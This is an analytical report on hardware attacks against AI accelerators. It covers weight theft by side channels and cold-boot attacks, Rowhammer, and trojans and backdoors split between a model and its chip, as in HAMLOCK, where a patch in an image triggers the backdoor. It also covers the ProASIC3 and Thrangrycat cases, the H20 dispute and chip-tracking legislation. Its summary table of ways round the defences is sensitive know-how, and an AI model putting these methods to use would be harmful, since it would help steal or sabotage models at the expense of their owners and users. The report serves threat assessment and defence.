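Thieves who want the weights face a problem of scale. Lee and colleagues compare the task with recovering a cipher key of 128 or 256 bits. The 9.7 million weights of the image network VGG-11 come to about 155 million bits at 16 bits each. Qaiss and colleagues found that the number of traces needed for a working copy grows exponentially with the number of layers. Even without noise, their attack needed four times as many traces for 11 layers (20,000) as for eight (5,000). If that rate held, a network with L layers would need about:

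20,000 × 4^((L − 11) / 3)

This gives two million traces for 21 layers, which is consistent with the attack failing on the 21-layer ResNet-18 with 200,000 traces. It gives more than 10²¹ for the 96 layers of GPT-3. The forecast is weak because it is based on only two networks and language models have a different structure. Even so, better measuring equipment is unlikely to make up for a difference that large.

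Attacking through software is often easier. An attacker who has taken over the host may not need to attack the accelerator. A dishonest employee can copy the weight file, and someone who only wants a similar model can send the original many inputs and train another network on its outputs. Sabotage can also be done by simpler means, since a person who can put a patch on a stop sign to trigger a backdoor can also remove the sign.

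Fear of discovery should deter suppliers. A supplier that plants a trojan leaves lasting evidence against itself with its own customers.

Finally, there is little sign that anyone is carrying out these attacks. *HAMLOCK*, which describes a backdoor split between model and chip, acknowledges a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" involving deep learning accelerators.

The lack of known incidents is weaker evidence than it seems, because few people check for trojans. If ten products contained trojans and each trojan had a 5% chance of discovery, the chance that nobody would have found any of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. *HAMLOCK* adds that a failure caused by a trojan would look like a random hardware glitch. This is only partly true, since a trojan that reacts to a patch in an image should react again when an investigator replays the image, while a glitch normally won't recur. The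 lack of incidents is therefore good evidence against frequent, visible sabotage, but much weaker evidence against trojans that nobody has activated yet, or against theft, which thieves have no reason to announce.

### How researchers got round the obstacles

Researchers have found at least a partial way round most of these obstacles.

| Obstacle | Attack it limits | Published way round it | How it was shown |
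|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker can't touch the device | power measurement, voltage glitches | rent space on the same FPGA | real hardware |
| The server encrypts its memory | theft of data and models | put a cheap interposer on the memory bus and forge attestations | real hardware |
| The network's structure is unknown | weight recovery | compare traces, layer by layer, with those of an identical device | real hardware |
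| Many units compute at once | weight recovery | predict the combined power use of all threads that share a weight | real hardware, one layer only |
| Deep layers reveal less about their weights | copying a whole network | settle for an approximate copy | simulation without noise |
| Error correction repairs flipped bits | Rowhammer | flip several bits in one block | real hardware |
| The model doesn't exist when the chip is made | trojans that replace weights | program the trojan after deployment | real FPGA, only argued for ASICs |
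| The attacker never learns the weights | trojans that force a chosen answer | paste a misleading patch into the image | simulation |
| The foundry sees only a layout | trojans added at the foundry | search the netlist for a known pattern | simulation on layouts of cryptographic chips |
| Scanners examine the model | backdoors | leave the last step to the chip | simulation, with the circuit's size estimated |

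Six of the ten methods worked on real hardware, so neither the attacks nor the obstacles are purely theoretical. But researchers usually removed one obstacle at a time, and an attacker may face several at once. If an attack has four independent steps and each works half the time, the attack succeeds once in 16 attempts on average. However, an attacker can retry and can choose the easiest route, so the defender has to consider all of them.

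Some obstacles have also shrunk quickly. Warnecke and colleagues called Rowhammer unreliable in practice, partly because earlier work had found that a single bit flip could take days. Since then, flips have become far easier to cause on graphics cards, some backdoors need only one flip, and equipment for reading a server's memory traffic has become much cheaper. The depth of modern networks remains more of an obstacle, because even approximate copying fails at realistic noise levels.

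### A thief with one device

An attacker who buys or steals a device has unlimited time with it and can open it, choose its inputs and risk breaking it. Qaiss and colleagues point out that companies increasingly run their models on cameras, drones and vehicles, which puts the models in the hands of people the companies have no reason to trust.

The host is the best first target for this attacker. The cold-boot attack on a Raspberry Pi recovered almost all the weights for less than $10, far less than side-channel attacks cost. If the host is well protected, electromagnetic measurements can still reveal the network's structure in a few days, and that may be enough if the owner started from a public model.

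Keeping all the weights on the chip makes theft harder but may not prevent it. Lee and colleagues describe two ways to attack on-chip memory. One uses the memory's separate power supply to preserve its contents, and the other recovers a secret from the lasting imprint it left on the memory cells. Researchers have shown both attacks only on ordinary processors, but Lee and colleagues think they could also work on accelerators.

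A thief would struggle to recover a large model's weights by power analysis, and has little to gain from sabotaging a device they own. Buying a second-hand datacentre GPU doesn't help, because the model isn't on it. A thief could therefore realistically steal only a small or medium-sized model from a cheap device. This is probably the most likely attack in the field, since it takes little money and no accomplices.

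### A dishonest supplier

A supplier that builds a custom accelerator for one customer's network receives the model, which other attackers struggle to get. *HAMLOCK* notes that a hardware vendor also needs a small set of test data to check the chip's performance, so the supplier can expect to receive some ordinary images too. A customer that trained the model itself may see no reason to examine it again when the chip comes back.

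Such a supplier does not need side channels, because it can copy the model. Its best option for sabotage is a backdoor split between the model and the chip, since it controls both. A supplier of design software, which may never see the model, could instead add a trojan like the one in FINN.

A chip supplier has little motive to carry out these attacks, which is the main reason to doubt them. It gains nothing when a customer's cars misread stop signs, and it could lose all its customers if someone traced the fault to its chips. Selling surplus chips on the side is a more common temptation. But a bribed or threatened employee doesn't share the supplier's interests. Small makers of custom chips look more exposed than buyers of standard GPUs, because they hand more of the work to one outside firm and have fewer ways to check it.

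### A state with influence over a foundry

Warnecke and colleagues consider military and aerospace systems the clearest targets for an attacker with a state's resources, because these systems increasingly depend on neural networks for critical functions.

A state can combine kinds of access that other attackers can't. For example, a foundry could add a programmable trojan, and an intelligence service could later obtain the model and program the trojan. If the state couldn't reach the devices again, it could instead use a wiring change that makes a chip wear out early.

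States can also break into computers, which usually costs less and puts their own industry at less risk. If customers found a state's trojan in one chip, they would have reason to distrust every chip from that country's factories. A trojan makes sense mainly where hacking fails, such as in a weapon that never connects to a network or a system whose owner checks the software carefully. *HAMLOCK* gives the example of a trojan that activates only after months of operation in a military system. Such attacks are likely to be rare, which is reasonable reassurance for a shop with a smart camera. It is much less reassuring for a defence ministry, because the targets would be the systems where a failure does the most harm.

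### The disputed backdoor in a military-grade FPGA

*HAMLOCK* supports its assumptions by citing documented silicon backdoors in military-grade FPGAs and in secure boot hardware. Both cases are real, but neither involved a neural network accelerator, and calling either one a backdoor is debatable.

In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs published *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, a study of the ProASIC3, an FPGA from the American manufacturer Actel. Using a sensitive form of side-channel analysis, they found undocumented functions behind the chip's test port and extracted a secret key that unlocked them. With this key, they reported, an attacker could read the design loaded on the chip, change it or permanently damage the device. They attributed the functions to the manufacturer.

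Microsemi, which had bought Actel, replied that it could neither confirm nor deny the findings because the researchers had not given it the necessary technical details or access to their equipment. It denied designing any feature that bypasses a customer's security settings. Microsemi said the chip had an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, which the company normally disabled before shipping. On a chip that a customer had programmed, only the customer's own passcode could open the facility, and customers could choose a setting that blocked passcode access completely.

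Both accounts say that the chip contained privileged test circuitry, but they differ on what to call it and whether an outsider could use it without the customer's permission. Some early news coverage blamed China, but the researchers had presented no evidence of Chinese involvement.

The case shows that a manufactured chip can contain powerful functions its buyers don't know about, and that side-channel analysis can find them. If the researchers were right, someone with the key could copy or replace an accelerator running on such an FPGA. The case doesn't show that a foundry altered a chip without its designer's knowledge, or that anyone used the functions in an attack.

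### The Thrangrycat flaw

In 2019, Red Balloon Security disclosed a flaw, called Thrangrycat, in the hardware that protects the startup of many Cisco routers and switches. This hardware, Cisco's Trust Anchor module, is supposed to stop a device from running altered startup software. The module relied on an FPGA, and Cisco stored the FPGA's bitstream in memory that an attacker with full control of the device's software could rewrite. By changing the bitstream, the attacker could disable the check.

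The researchers showed that an attacker with an administrator's login could carry out the attack remotely by combining this flaw with a second one in the software of some devices. Cisco confirmed the problem, issued fixes and said it knew of no malicious use. In most cases, the repair meant reprogramming a hardware component on site, and a failed attempt could leave the device unusable.

Thrangrycat was a design mistake, and nobody has shown that anyone planted it. *HAMLOCK* mentions it in connection with dishonest design tools, but the flaw was in how Cisco protected the finished bitstream, not in the tools that produced it. It matters for accelerators because Warnecke and colleagues programmed their trojan in much the same way, by loading a new bitstream. An attacker could therefore install a trojan over a network on an accelerator that runs on a badly protected FPGA, without access to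 the supply chain. An accelerator built as an ASIC has no bitstream to replace, so Thrangrycat is not evidence that someone could do the same to a TPU.

### China's questions about the H20

The best-known accusation against an AI chip concerns NVIDIA's H20, a less capable GPU that the company designed for China to comply with US export rules. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over what it called "backdoor safety risks" (Fortune, 2025). The regulator wanted NVIDIA to explain whether someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely.

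Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's reasons for the summons. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts who had reportedly said that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Its statement described no suspicious circuit, signal or test result. Even if the experts were right that NVIDIA could build such features, that would not show that the H20 contained one.

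A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, but NVIDIA had reason to worry. In 2023, the same regulator ruled that the American memory maker Micron had failed a security review, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using Micron's chips.

NVIDIA replied the same day that its chips contained no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that such features would also help hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it.

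According to an undated account in CPO Magazine, no public evidence supported the accusation. NVIDIA's denial isn't proof either, since the company has an interest in denying it and a buyer can't confirm the denial without inspecting the chip. The burden of proof still lies with the accuser, because nobody can prove that billions of transistors contain nothing hidden.

Suspicion of a backdoor was enough to affect sales of NVIDIA's H20 chip. According to the US think tank Brookings, Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy the H20, citing security, and NVIDIA stopped making it. The authorities may also have had other motives, since China was trying to build up its own chip industry and US officials had publicly described the H20 as outdated. The episode shows that governments take the possibility of a hardware backdoor seriously, or find it useful in a trade dispute, but it adds nothing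 to the technical evidence.

### US proposals for location checks

The US proposals that worried the Chinese regulator have since moved forward. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a location check that helps reveal smuggling. Its supporters want to enforce existing export limits rather than detect trojans, which a location check wouldn't find.

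One way to check a location is to send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, which sets an upper limit:

distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × reply time / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network also causes delays. The method also works only if the person who has the chip, who may be the smuggler, cannot extract its signing key.

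Other methods would also satisfy the bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version allows mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, and even periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. The requirement would apply within a year of enactment. Rehman objects that the inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could move the chips before the inspectors arrived.

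The chip industry has given mixed signals about whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him they could track the chips. They never put this in writing.

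NVIDIA had by then built its own version. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) describes an optional software update that uses the confidential computing functions of NVIDIA's newest GPUs. This fits the company's public position: it accepts software that customers control but rejects permanent switches in the hardware.

In December 2026, congressional negotiators included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports in the annual defence bill. As of December 9, the House and Senate had not yet held their final votes (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). The proposal was close to becoming law, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

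A publicly known location check is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because it isn't hidden, but it could still create a weakness. It could leak a chip's location to the wrong people, and if it can also switch chips off, an attacker who took it over could stop many machines at once. The March text requires a way to detect smuggled chips, which doesn't in itself require remote shutdown.

### Public money for domestic chipmaking

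Governments spend far more on factories than on inspecting chips for trojans. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for manufacturing incentives. The European Chips Act of 2023 is meant to raise €43 billion in public and private investment by 2030. In 2024, China set up its third state investment fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* says that China also offers its chip companies tax incentives and presses its AI companies to buy from them.

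The American and European laws had other motives besides the difficulty of verifying what a chip contains, which Warnecke and colleagues emphasise. Both followed a global chip shortage, and governments also wanted jobs, a lead in technology and protection against a war or blockade that cut off supplies from Taiwan. The sums therefore don't show how likely governments think trojans are.

The money would also address only part of the danger. A trusted domestic foundry makes it harder for a foreign state to alter a layout, but it would still manufacture any trojan that an IP vendor or design house had already put in the design. It also wouldn't stop a thief who has one device, because that attack works just as well on a chip without a trojan.
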